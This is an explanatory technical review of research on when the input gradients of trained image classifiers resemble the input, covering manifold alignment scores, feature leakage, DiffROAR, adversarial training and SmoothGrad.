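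The theorem requires starting weights that get exponentially smaller as the number of training images grows, far below those in normal use. Min and colleagues used less extreme starting weights in their experiment, with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶. They trained a network with 50 hidden units to distinguish the MNIST digits 0 and 1, after subtracting the average image. At first, every unit's weights were nearly perpendicular to the sum of the images in each class. After about 2,000 iterations, the weights were well aligned with these sums. The alignment then dropped as the loss began to fall. Min and colleagues suspect this happened because the digits do not fully satisfy their assumption. After 15,000 iterations, the average weights of the two groups of units, displayed as images, still matched the average digits well.

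During the alignment phase, the two class sums were almost exact opposites, so every unit had nearly the same template or its negative. The gradient of such a network resembles an average 0 minus an average 1, or the reverse, for every image. It would look like a digit, but a slanted 1 and an upright 1 would have nearly the same gradient. Class averages are therefore enough to make a gradient recognisable, but it can show the shape of a particular handwritten digit only if the units have learned different patterns.

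### The average gradient outer product

A single picture cannot show whether training concentrates gradients on relevant pixels in general. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, combine the gradients of the network's output f for all n training images into the average gradient outer product,

G = (1/n) Σ_i ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ

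The diagonal entries of G are the average squared derivatives with respect to each pixel, which *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) describes as a measure of each input's importance. Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that in a trained network, G is proportional to W₁ᵀW₁, which measures how strongly the first layer responds to each pixel and pair of pixels. They propose the same relation for every later layer, with the layer's input in place of the image.

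In four tasks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, the correlation between the two matrices ranged from 0.970 for neckties to 0.998 for smiling. In networks with five hidden layers trained on 121 tabular datasets, the median correlation was above 0.85. The first-layer weights in the tabular networks started near zero, and the comparison used the trained weights minus the starting weights. The tabular result therefore mainly reflects what the networks learned and understates how much of the starting weights remains in ordinary networks. The relation reportedly also holds with Adam.

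Part of the agreement follows from the chain rule. Since ∇f = W₁ᵀ ∂f/∂z₁, the gradient matrix is

G = W₁ᵀ K W₁

where K is the average outer product of the backward signals ∂f/∂z₁. If K were the identity matrix, G would equal W₁ᵀW₁ exactly, in a trained or an untrained network. Beaglehole and colleagues therefore checked how much depends on K. In their artificial task, the correlation after training was 0.93. When they replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, the correlation dropped to 0.53. So training also aligns the first-layer weights with the signals that return from above.

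Beaglehole and colleagues' explanation starts with the same update as the weighted sum. Early in training, the weight changes are sums of backward signals times training images. The matrix of weight changes depends on the kernel between training images, and the gradient matrix depends on the square of that kernel. A matrix and its square have the same eigenvectors, so the two results are often similar. They also constructed a dataset for which the two differ, so the agreement depends on the data.

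The most useful pictures come from tasks where we can check what the network uses. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained two networks to recognise glasses in 96×96-pixel photographs of faces, one fully and the other with its first layer frozen at random values. Both fitted the training data equally well, but the fully trained network had a much lower test error, and the diagonal of its W₁ᵀW₁ developed a pattern in the shape of glasses. The shape can appear in an average only because the glasses are in roughly the same place in every photograph.

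The pattern can lie outside the object that the label names. A network trained on photographs of planes and trucks with a small star added in the corner, in a different colour for each class, relied only on the star. Another network recognised lipstick with 90.79 percent accuracy, but its gradients were large around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with the same person's lips reduced the accuracy by 3.66 points, while replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.22 points, which confirms that the gradients were large at pixels the network used.

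Another test with the star used a training set of 500 planes and 53 trucks. When the network reached nearly 100 percent training accuracy, its test accuracy was still around 80 percent and the star had not yet appeared in the first-layer weights. With further training, the average gradients concentrated on the star and test accuracy rose to 99.38 percent. As in Beaglehole and colleagues' experiment with large starting weights, the network fitted the training set before it learned a visible pattern.

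These results are strong evidence that training directs gradients towards features that predict the label. The evidence that each gradient resembles its own image is weaker, because squaring removes the signs and averaging removes the differences between photographs. A network with a single glasses-shaped template would give a perfect result, even though its gradient for a face without glasses would also show glasses.

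### Does the gradient move towards the directions of the activations?

Kang and colleagues tracked gradients while training a network with three convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, with five random initialisations. At each hidden layer, they used principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. They then measured how much of the variance of the Jacobian (the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to that layer's activations) lies along those directions.

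The share rose with training, and relatively few components came to explain a significant fraction of the Jacobian's variance. The weighted sum predicts this, because training adds only patterns that have occurred as activations, while random weights are not biased towards the directions of those patterns. Kang and colleagues describe the response to perturbations outside the activations' directions as essentially undefined and driven by the random initial weights.

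They add that the Jacobian needs substantially more components than the activations do, for two reasons. The learned part contains activations from all of training, while the analysis used only those of the current network. The backward signals also weight the components differently, so a direction in which the activations vary little can still strongly affect the output. An example would be a texture that is rare but decisive for one class.

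The measurements begin at the first hidden layer, so they do not show that the gradient at the pixels aligns with natural images. Alignment scores at the input measure this directly for large trained models. Alignment with a subspace is also weaker than resemblance, because a gradient made up entirely of directions in which photographs vary can still mix them in a way that looks like no photograph.

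### Do the labels have to be correct?

The weighted sum contains training images whatever their labels, because the labels affect only the coefficients. In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. The networks' accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. They then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels, using the same test images.

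The logit gradients changed substantially. Gradient times input and integrated gradients also changed, particularly in sign, but still showed the digit, as expected of methods that multiply by the image. Correct labels therefore affect how the gradient looks. But this test, like the parameter-randomisation test, compares maps only with each other, so the digit could be just as visible in the gradients of a network trained without correct labels.

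If the two labels in the four-pixel example are swapped, one step gives the weights (−0.225, −0.725, 0.674, 0.174) instead of (0.775, 0.275, −0.326, −0.826). Both sets of weights give the first two pixels the opposite sign from the last two, so someone looking at them would see the same two shapes with light and dark reversed. But the rank correlation between the two sets is −0.6, so by that measure the gradient has changed drastically.

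In Shi and colleagues' model, the relevant patterns add up because they occur more often with one label. Shuffling many labels, unlike swapping two, removes this connection. Images of the same digit then enter the sum with both signs, so the class averages largely cancel. The network still has to memorise each training image, which requires coefficients specific to that image.

This suggests that after training on shuffled labels, a network's gradient would be most likely to resemble the input when the input is a training image, because an image normally shares more gates with itself than with any other. For a new digit, the gradient would be a mixture of memorised digits with unrelated signs. It should look less like static than an untrained network's gradient because it would consist largely of strokes, but those strokes would not necessarily form the new digit.

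## How much of a trained network's gradient follows the image?

The patterns that training adds to the gradient may be only a small part of it. In photo classifiers trained in the ordinary way, the gradient points only slightly more towards natural changes of the image than a random vector does. The patterns people see in a gradient may also lie on pixels that the network did not rely on.

### The alignment score

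Adding random numbers to the pixels of a portrait gives a noisy portrait. Only a few kinds of change, such as turning the head or moving the light, give another plausible portrait. Researchers therefore picture natural images as lying near a surface, the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. The directions that run along this surface at a given image form the surface's tangent space at that image.

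The alignment score measures how much of a gradient g lies in the tangent space:

alignment score = ‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖

Here P projects a vector onto the tangent space. The score is 1 for a gradient that lies entirely in the tangent space and 0 for one that is perpendicular to it.

Even a random vector scores about √(k/d), because each of the k tangent directions contains on average 1/d of the vector's squared length, as with the gradients of untrained networks. A 64×64 colour image has 12,288 values, so with 128 tangent directions the baseline is √(128/12,288), or about 0.10.

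Nobody knows the true manifold of photographs, so researchers substitute a generator, a network that turns k numbers into an image. Slightly changing one of these numbers moves the image in one tangent direction. A gradient's score measures how much of it lies along these tangent directions. Increasing k raises every gradient's score, so a score means little without its baseline.

A gradient can score high without resembling the image. If the gradient of a portrait consisted solely of the change that opens the mouth, it would score 1 but show only the mouth.

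### Gradients of face classifiers

Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, measured alignment during model inversion attacks. An attacker who has a face classifier but not its training photographs tries to reconstruct the face of a person in the training set. The attacker generates a face and repeatedly adjusts the generator's k input numbers to lower the classifier's loss for that person. Each adjustment requires computing the input gradient at the current face.

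These gradients looked very noisy. For the scores, Peng and colleagues used two classifiers trained on CelebA:

- A VGG16 for 64×64 images, attacked with a generator that has 100 numbers. The baseline is 0.090. They recorded scores over 1,200 steps for 1,000 generated faces of each of 25 people.
- A ResNet-18 for 224×224 images, attacked with a generator that has 512 numbers and learned from FFHQ, another collection of faces. The baseline is 0.058. They recorded scores over 100 steps for 50 generated faces of each of 50 people.

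In both cases the scores were only slightly above the baseline. The classifier became steadily more confident that the generated face showed the intended person, while the alignment stayed low. Scores were higher in an attack whose generator also receives the person's label, where the baseline is the 0.10 calculated above.

Gradients might align better at real photographs than at half-finished generated faces, which are unusual inputs. Peng and colleagues tested this on classifiers for 100 people, using the part of the image generator Stable Diffusion that expands 256 numbers into a 64×64 picture, which makes the baseline 0.144. At training photographs, the logit gradients scored about 0.15 in a VGG16 and 0.175 in a FaceNet, a face recognition network. That FaceNet identified 96.53 percent of its test photographs correctly, so a classifier can be accurate without a well-aligned gradient.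 Among VGG16 networks saved at different stages of training, the scores hardly varied with accuracy.

A low score does not prove that the rest of the gradient is noise. If a classifier tells people apart by skin texture that the generator cannot vary, a gradient that follows this texture counts as unaligned.

Even a small aligned part of the gradient can be useful to an attacker. In the attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA, a separate classifier recognised the intended person in 86 percent of the reconstructed faces. The attack succeeds despite the noise because it can change the image only along the generator's tangent directions, so the rest of the gradient has no effect. However, the generator could already produce faces, and the attack recovers the appearance of a class, so its success is not evidence that anyone could recover the particular image at which the gradient was computed.

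### Digits and photographs

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) report a stronger relation in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*. The logit gradient of the predicted class was more aligned than a random vector on all six of their datasets, and on handwritten digits its alignment was three times the random baseline.

Much of the difference comes from how they obtained the manifold. For the digits, they trained a generator on MNIST that turns 10 numbers into an image, then trained the classifier on images from that generator. Every training image therefore lay exactly on a known 10-dimensional surface. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, they passed the originals through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and trained the classifier on the reconstructions. In both experiments, the training images contained only detail that the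 generator could produce. Peng and colleagues trained their classifiers on real photographs, which contain other detail too. In their attacks, the generator and the classifier were also trained on different photographs.

The last column of the table estimates how much of the gradient is aligned with the tangent space beyond chance, assuming that the gradient is the sum of a vector inside the tangent space and a random vector. If the vector inside the tangent space accounts for a share a of the squared length, the squared score is a + (1 − a)·k/d, and solving for a gives the estimate.

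| Classifier and images | k | d | Baseline | Score | Aligned share beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, digits | 10 | 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 8.7% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 144 | 3,072 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 2.7% |
| VGG16, faces | 256 | 12,288 | 0.14 | about 0.15 | about 0.2% |
| FaceNet, faces | 256 | 12,288 | 0.14 | 0.175 | 1.0% |

The table suggests that the disagreement is mostly between digits and photographs. The CIFAR-10 and FaceNet scores are both about 1.2 times their baselines. The CIFAR-10 score is less certain than the others because it averages over the pictures in a user study, which came from a pool of only 15 cases. Bordt and colleagues give its baseline as about 0.20, but calculating it from 144 and 3,072 gives 0.22.

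The baseline for their chest X-rays has a similar problem. They state 0.20, but the dimensions they list, 7,168 and 57,344, give 0.35. The stated value would be right if the network received each grey image as three identical colour channels. Otherwise, the X-ray result would have to be compared with the much higher baseline of 0.35.

### Alignment during training

Bordt and colleagues also tracked the digit classifier through training. At initialisation, its gradients were no better aligned than random vectors. Alignment rose quickly in the first steps, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. The hidden units in Min and colleagues' digit network behaved similarly. So longer training does not necessarily make the gradient follow the image more. Peng and colleagues may have seen steady scores because all their saved networks were past the early rise.

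Alignment also rose when Bordt and colleagues trained the network on random labels. This supports the expectation that a network that has memorised shuffled labels has gradients made of strokes instead of random noise, but it does not show whether those strokes form the digit in the input.

High accuracy does not guarantee alignment, even in theory. Bordt and colleagues construct data along a closed curve, half of which runs along the first coordinate and half perpendicular to it. The label is the sign of the first coordinate, so a classifier whose gradient always points along that coordinate can make no test errors. Its gradient lies in the tangent space for about half of the data and is perpendicular to it for the other half.

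The unaligned part of the gradient could be left over from the random starting weights. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) argue against this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* On four image datasets, they found that each pixel's derivatives before and after training were uncorrelated, and that those after training were at least ten times as large. But a leftover could still be present, because it depends on the error signal as well as the starting weights, and training changes the error signal. A different error signal can make the leftover uncorrelated with the original gradient even if the starting weights have not changed, and a larger one can make the leftover larger. Woerl and colleagues' finding that gradients differ between networks with different starting weights is more direct evidence, and it suggests that some of the unaligned part does come from those weights.

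### What the aligned part looks like

Bordt and colleagues split the digit classifier's gradients into an aligned part, which lies in the tangent space and had a clear structure, and an unaligned part, which consisted of unrelated positive and negative spots. For a 3, the aligned part was negative where extra strokes would turn the digit into an 8. In a study, 30 students judged the aligned part more structured in 580 of 600 comparisons and the unaligned part more structured in none.

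We can learn little about the network from this result, because the projection itself creates the structure. A generator of digits has only digit-like tangent directions, so even a random vector looks like strokes after projection. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge this and show such examples. For the same reason, a clear face in the projected gradient of a face classifier is not evidence that the face came from the classifier.

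In another, more informative comparison, the students saw two unprojected maps for the same digit, made by randomly chosen attribution methods. They judged the map with the higher alignment score to be more structured 315 times and the other map 143 times. The average scores were 0.38 and 0.32, so people noticed fairly small differences. With photographs, the students judged that gradient times input highlighted the object better than the plain gradient 217 times, and the reverse 36 times. The scores were 0.43 and 0.27, but gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the photograph itself, which could explain both its higher score and the students' preference.

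### Do large gradients mark informative pixels?

A gradient can look like the object and still be misleading about which pixels matter. Shah and colleagues tested the common assumption that pixels with larger derivatives matter more for the prediction. Their procedure, DiffROAR, has four steps:

1. Train a network and rank the pixel values of every image by the absolute size of the logit gradient of the predicted class.
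2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top-ranked values, for example the top 10 percent, and sets the others to zero. Make another copy that keeps only the bottom 10 percent.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy.
4. Subtract the test accuracy on the bottom copy from the test accuracy on the top copy.

If the new networks reached 60 percent on the top copy and 65 percent on the bottom copy, the result would be −5 points. A random ranking gives zero on average. Retraining is necessary because the original network was not trained on images with most of their values missing, so it could make errors just because these images are unfamiliar.

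The result was positive for fully connected networks trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and about zero on Fashion-MNIST. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ten groups of ImageNet classes, it was negative whenever the copies kept less than about 40 percent of the values, so the values with the smallest derivatives were more useful to a new network than those with the largest. With the gradient of the loss, the result was also negative below about 30 percent. Results for other designs were less clear. On CIFAR-10 with 20 percent of the values kept, they were about −5 points for DenseNet-121, 2 for Inception v3 and 1 for VGG11.

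If a gradient is mostly noise, ranking pixels by it is nearly random, so the result should be near zero. A negative result needs another explanation, which could be how the selected pixels are spread across the image. Suppose the derivatives are random but twice as large on average in the left half of an image as in the right. About 95 percent of the top tenth of pixels then lies in the left half, while the bottom tenth has one third of its pixels on the left and two thirds on the right. The bottom copy is therefore a fairly even sample of the whole picture, and a new network may learn more from it even if the object is on the left. Nobody appears to have tested this on Shah and colleagues' networks.

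DiffROAR also has a more basic limitation, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original one. Bordt and colleagues showed why this matters when they ran the older test on which DiffROAR builds, removing the top-ranked pixels from their generated digits and retraining. The best ranking came from the tangent space alone, without using the classifier. Such a test measures which pixels are informative in the data, and these need not be the pixels a particular network uses.

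Ranking the derivatives by absolute size also discards their signs. When Shah and colleagues used signed derivatives instead for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the results improved for copies that kept less than half of the values. Badger's flower pictures include the signs, so a negative DiffROAR result does not contradict what he saw.

### Digits in the empty block

Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which only one part of each image is informative, so that they wouldn't have to guess what a network uses. Each BlockMNIST image consists of two 28×28 blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains a square with diagonal lines that is identical in every image, so it can't help with classification. The digit is in the top block in half of the images and in the bottom block in the rest.

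A fully connected network and a ResNet-18 both reached 99.99 percent test accuracy. Setting the useless block to zero changed almost no predictions, so the networks relied on the digit. Yet their gradients were large in both blocks and showed digit-like patterns in the useless one. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because features that are informative in other images appear in the gradient where this image has none.

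In a control version of the dataset, the digit is always in the top block. The gradients of ordinarily trained networks then highlighted the digit and were weak in the block below, and the fraction of the largest derivatives that fell in this useless block dropped substantially. The same contrast appeared with other pairs of digits and with all ten. The useless block looks the same in both versions, so its own lines can't explain the large derivatives there in the original version. They must occur because digits sometimes appear in that position in the training set.

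The weighted sum of training images may explain the leakage. If images with the digit at the bottom share active units with images that have it on top, their strokes enter the lower block of the latter's gradients. Convolution did not prevent the leakage. The ResNet-18 also treated the two positions differently, since networks trained with the digit always on top reached only about 55 percent accuracy when it was at the bottom.

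An even simpler dataset shows that leakage can be complete. Each input has ten values. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which is also the label, and all others are zero. Adding up the first five values classifies every input correctly. The gradient of this sum is

(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

whichever of the five values contains the signal. A ReLU network with 10,000 hidden units could have learned to highlight only the value in use, but after ordinary training it gave all five equal weight. Shah and colleagues also prove that for data of this kind, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can separate the classes by the largest possible margin and have exactly this pattern in its loss gradient. They prove that such a solution exists, which is weaker than proving that training always finds it.

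The gradient is still correct when leakage occurs. A derivative in the useless block measures the effect of a small change there, and drawing part of a 0 in that block would make the network more likely to answer "0". But the derivative doesn't show that the network used what is already in the block. The useless block is an important counterexample to the idea that the gradient resembles the input, because the gradient there shows shapes from other images instead of the lines in the input. Similarly, petals in the gradient of a flower photograph could appear over empty grass if other training photographs have flowers in that position. Computing gradients for photographs without flowers would be a simple test.

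Later results fit this account. Bordt and colleagues cite BlockMNIST as a case where even the tangent space measures importance poorly, since a natural change to an irrelevant object is still a natural change. They conclude that alignment is necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' lipstick network had large gradients at the eyes and did rely on them. This is consistent with feature leakage, because the eyes are in nearly the same place in all of their photographs, as the digit is in the control version of BlockMNIST, so there was little opportunity for leakage.

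### Why a flower can still be visible

A gradient can show a recognisable flower even when its alignment score is close to chance, because the score compares lengths over all pixel values, whereas a viewer sees whole regions and lines.

In the FaceNet row of the table, about 1 percent of the gradient's squared length follows the photograph. Suppose the rest is independent noise. At a typical pixel, the part that follows the photograph is about a tenth as strong as the noise. If this part has the same sign throughout a petal, averaging over n of its pixels leaves it unchanged but reduces the noise by a factor of √n.

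| Region averaged | Pixels | Strength relative to noise |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10×10 | 100 | 1 |
| 30×30 | 900 | 3 |

A petal that covers 900 pixels of a 256×256 photograph could therefore stand out clearly. Long edges are also easier to see, because the eye follows them across many pixels. If the aligned part is concentrated in a quarter of the image, it is twice as strong there as it would be if spread evenly. In an untrained network whose derivatives are independent from pixel to pixel, averaging reveals nothing, because no part of the gradient keeps the same sign across a petal.

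This calculation shows only that a flower can be visible even when the alignment score is low. Nobody has published alignment scores for Badger's flower networks, so their gradients may be better aligned than those of face classifiers. His networks had to distinguish five kinds of flower, which differ in colour and overall shape, while the face classifiers had to distinguish up to 1,000 people, who differ in finer details. Averaging preserves broad shapes much better than fine details.

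## What makes the gradient of a trained network clearer?

Most of an ordinary photo classifier's input gradient does not resemble the image. The part that doesn't could be left over from the random starting weights, come from gates that switch erratically between similar images, or consist of faint patterns that help with classification but mean nothing to a viewer. Methods that make the gradient clearer affect some of these causes more than others, so their results help distinguish them.

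Adversarial training, penalties on the gradient's length and rewards for alignment change the weights, and therefore what the network computes. Averaging gradients over altered copies of an image and softening the gates in the backward pass change only the resulting picture, leaving the network and its predictions as they were.

### Training on the worst nearby image

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss within a distance ε of each image:

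min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for all the weights and biases. For each batch, the procedure first searches for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, usually with a few steps along the input gradient, and then updates the weights on the perturbed images. When ε is small, the loss is nearly linear around x, so the worst perturbation points along the input gradient and the inner maximum is about L + ε‖∇ₓL‖. Adversarial training is therefore roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on the length of the input gradient.

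Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, displayed the loss gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks and found those of the adversarially trained networks much easier for people to recognise. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) also describes the robust network's gradient as showing the shape of the object, while the ordinary network's looks more like random noise. It adds that other ways of making networks robust seem to have the same effect.

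The effect does not require class labels. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) trains networks to retain information about the image even under adversarial perturbations, and differentiates that objective instead of a classification loss. On CIFAR-10, the gradients looked much less noisy and more like the original images than those from the non-robust version, although this is again a judgement by eye.

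Robust classifiers are usually less accurate, and a toy model by Tsipras and colleagues suggests a reason that is also relevant to the gradient. The label is +1 or −1. One input value equals the label 95 percent of the time. Each of d other, weaker values is random, with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted slightly, by η, towards the label. Averaging the weak values reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √d, so with η = 3/√d a classifier that uses only this average is right more than 99 percent of the time. But an adversary who shifts every weak value by 2η away from the label reverses the sign of the average's mean, and accuracy falls below 1 percent. A robust classifier has to rely on the single strong value, so it is right only 95 percent of the time.

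The accurate classifier's gradient is spread over all the weak values, while the robust classifier's gradient has one large entry. The weak values do predict the label, so the diffuse gradient in this model is neither a leftover nor an effect of switching gates. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST, where ordinary training gave weight even to weakly correlated pixels and robust training gave them none.

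### Distance to the boundary in a linear classifier

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, connect robustness to resemblance mathematically. They define robustness at an image as the distance to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. A linear classifier that answers according to the sign of w·x has its boundary where w·x = 0. The shortest way there runs along w, and each unit of distance changes w·x by ‖w‖, so

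distance = |w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos(x, w)|

The vector w is also the logit gradient, so the distance is greatest when the gradient is proportional to the image. Etmann and colleagues call the quantity on the right the alignment. The name "image alignment" avoids confusion with the alignment score, which compares the gradient with the tangent space, not with the image.

The earlier four-pixel classifier, with the training images (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), can serve as an example.

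| Weights | Distance, first image | Distance, second image |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, −0.4), at the start | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| (2.90, 2.40, −2.40, −2.90), after 100 steps | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1.41 | 0 |

The third row is the same as the second, except that the leftover difference within each pair is removed. This slightly increases both distances without changing the classifier's answers on the training images. The last row matches the first image exactly, but it puts the second image on the boundary. A single template cannot align with every image, so a very robust classifier for varied images needs gradients that change with the input.

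A bias b changes the distance to |w·x + b|/‖w‖, which can exceed the image alignment by up to |b|/‖w‖. For a ReLU network, Etmann and colleagues divide the predicted class's lead over a rival by the length of that lead's gradient:

(s_i − s_j) / ‖∇ₓs_i − ∇ₓs_j‖

The smallest such value over all rivals estimates the distance to the boundary by treating the network as linear near the image. If the network has no biases, this estimate exactly equals the image alignment of the lead's gradient, because each logit is the dot product of its gradient and the image. If the network classifies the image correctly and nearly all the remaining probability belongs to one rival, the input gradient of the loss points almost exactly opposite to the lead's gradient, so the result also applies to the loss gradient.

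The equality also holds for random networks, where both sides are small, so it does not explain how training makes a network robust. It also guarantees little resemblance. For the colour photograph of length 443 from the earlier example, an estimated distance of 1 means that the cosine between the gradient and the image is 0.0023, the same as for a random vector. A distance of 5 gives 0.011, five times the chance level. Even after averaging over the 900 pixels of a petal, the part of the gradient proportional to the image would then be only about a third as strong as independent noise. The object visible in a robust network's gradient must therefore come mostly from patterns such as edges, which resemble the photograph without being proportional to its pixel values.

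Etmann and colleagues tested the relation on networks trained with a penalty on the squared length of the input gradient. They used 16 penalty strengths on MNIST and seven to fine-tune a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For each network they computed 1,000 adversarial examples with several attacks. The median image alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary on both datasets, though on MNIST it then seemed to level off. They caution that image alignment is an imperfect measure of what people find interpretable. Black pixels add nothing to the dot product whatever the gradient is there, and normalising the pixel values differently changes the result.

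### Robustness off the data manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, argue that general robustness matters less than robustness to off-manifold changes, which are perpendicular to the tangent space and turn a natural image into an unnatural one. Suppose that tiny random noise u changes an output by g·u, where g is the output's gradient. The average squared change is proportional to ‖g‖². The off-manifold part of the noise accounts for the share

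‖g − Pg‖² / ‖g‖² = 1 − (alignment score)²

where P again projects onto the tangent space. Low relative sensitivity to off-manifold noise and a high alignment score are therefore the same property. In the FaceNet with a score of 0.175, off-manifold noise accounts for 97 percent of the response, and 98 percent of all directions are off-manifold, so this network hardly distinguishes between natural and unnatural changes.

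The usual penalties treat all directions alike, so an equivalence cannot explain why robust training raises the score. Srinivas and colleagues attribute the rise to the classification loss, which treats directions differently. The squared length of the gradient is the sum of an on-manifold and an off-manifold part. The network has to respond to some on-manifold changes to tell natural images apart, so shrinking the on-manifold part eventually raises the classification loss. Shrinking the off-manifold part need not raise it, so training should shrink that part first. They support this with the linear case, in which weight decay leaves only a weighted sum of the training images, but they have no rigorous proof for deep networks.

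To test the idea, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of three kinds of regularisation: a penalty on the gradient's length, training on noisy images, and adversarial training. They used an autoencoder with 128 internal numbers to get the tangent spaces, then measured how far the outputs moved under on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations of the same size. As regularisation increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity at first stayed roughly constant. When on-manifold sensitivity also began to fall, accuracy dropped steeply. This order held for all three methods, as the argument implies.

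The networks with little regularisation were more sensitive to perturbations off the manifold than on it. If the same held for very small perturbations, their alignment scores would be below chance, whereas Bordt and colleagues had found scores slightly above chance on CIFAR-10. The two results may not conflict, because the perturbations in the later study had a finite size and Bordt and colleagues trained their classifier on an autoencoder's reconstructions.

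Srinivas and colleagues also measured how clear the gradients were. They used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, to estimate the direction in which each image would become more probable. They compared this direction with the classifier's gradient, using a similarity measure based on AlexNet activations that matches human judgements well. Similarity rose with regularisation, peaked at an intermediate strength and then declined. Adversarially trained networks showed the same rise and fall on a 64×64 version of ImageNet, so more robustness does not always make the gradient clearer.

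The main CIFAR-10 comparison used the sum of the logit gradients of all the classes. This sum contains only the part that the logit gradients have in common, which cancels in the input gradient of the loss. Repeating the comparison with the gradient of a single logit gave the same result, but that gradient also includes the common part. The measurements are therefore better evidence about logit gradients than about loss gradients. The pictures by Tsipras and colleagues are more direct evidence about loss gradients.

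The theory also predicts which part of the image should appear in the gradient. Srinivas and colleagues divide an image into a signal, such as a cat, and a distractor, such as a background unrelated to the label. They prove that the ideal classifier, which uses the exact probability of every image in every class, has zero gradient in the distractor. In an experiment modelled on BlockMNIST, they placed a letter A above or below each digit. An ordinary ResNet-18 was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and adversarial training made this difference much larger. Robust training should therefore reduce feature leakage. Srinivas and colleagues note that Shah and colleagues also found that robust networks' gradients highlight the informative regions.

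This account differs from the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues on what the noise is. If off-manifold directions carry no information about the label, the best possible classifier already has a clean gradient, and robust training brings a network closer to that classifier. In the toy model, the most accurate classifier relies on the weak values, so its gradient is diffuse, and making it cleaner reduces accuracy from the start. The CIFAR-10 results favour the first view for moderate regularisation, because accuracy fell steeply only when on-manifold sensitivity fell. Tsipras and colleagues found that accuracy declines as the adversary gets stronger, but this fits both views, since training against a strong adversary also makes the network insensitive to natural changes.

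### Rewarding alignment directly

Peng and colleagues rewarded the alignment score directly instead of training for robustness. They fine-tuned their face classifiers to minimise the cross-entropy loss minus β times the score, so a larger β gives a stronger reward. They again took the tangent spaces from Stable Diffusion's decoder. The table shows the original FaceNet and three fine-tuned versions. The third column gives the estimated share of the gradient's squared length that is aligned beyond chance, as in the earlier comparison of digits and photographs. The last column gives the percentage of model inversion attacks that reconstructed the intended person.

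| Network | Alignment score | Aligned share beyond chance | Test accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.175 | 1.0% | 96.53% | 77.92% |
| Model A | 0.253 | 4.4% | 94.92% | 79.68% |
| Model B | 0.339 | 9.6% | 93.75% | 80.76% |
| Model C | 0.406 | 14.7% | 91.80% | 69.72% |

The gradient pictures showed more recognisable features as the score rose. The first increases also helped the attacker, even though the classifier became less accurate. Peng and colleagues suggest that Model C resisted the attack better because too much alignment had harmed its ability to generalise. Even in Model C, about 84 percent of the gradient's squared length still lay outside the tangent space.

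To save computation, the fine-tuning rewarded the score of the sum of all the logit gradients, not the score of each one. This sum contains only the common part, as in the CIFAR-10 comparison, so a network could in principle get the whole reward by adding the same function, with a well-aligned gradient, to every logit. That would not change its predictions or its loss gradient. Accuracy dropped, so fine-tuning must have changed more than the common part. The gradients used in the attack also became better aligned, but such attacks can use the target class's logit as their loss, and the gradient of a logit includes the common part. It is therefore unclear how much the cross-entropy gradient improved.

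### Averaging gradients over altered copies

With enough noisy copies x + u of the image, SmoothGrad's average gradient approaches

E_u[∇ₓL(x + u)] = ∇ₓ E_u[L(x + u)]

This is the exact derivative of the average loss over noisy copies of x, not of the loss at x. It would be the network's true gradient only if the network's loss were itself that average.

Averaging removes only the noise that differs between copies. Suppose that 1 percent of a gradient's squared length is the same in all copies and the rest is independent. Averaging 50 gradients cuts the independent part of the squared length to a fiftieth, so the constant part becomes about a third of the total. In a linear classifier, every copy has the same gradient, so averaging changes nothing, however noisy the weights are. Averaging should therefore reduce the noise from shattered gradients but not fixed noise left over from the starting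 weights.

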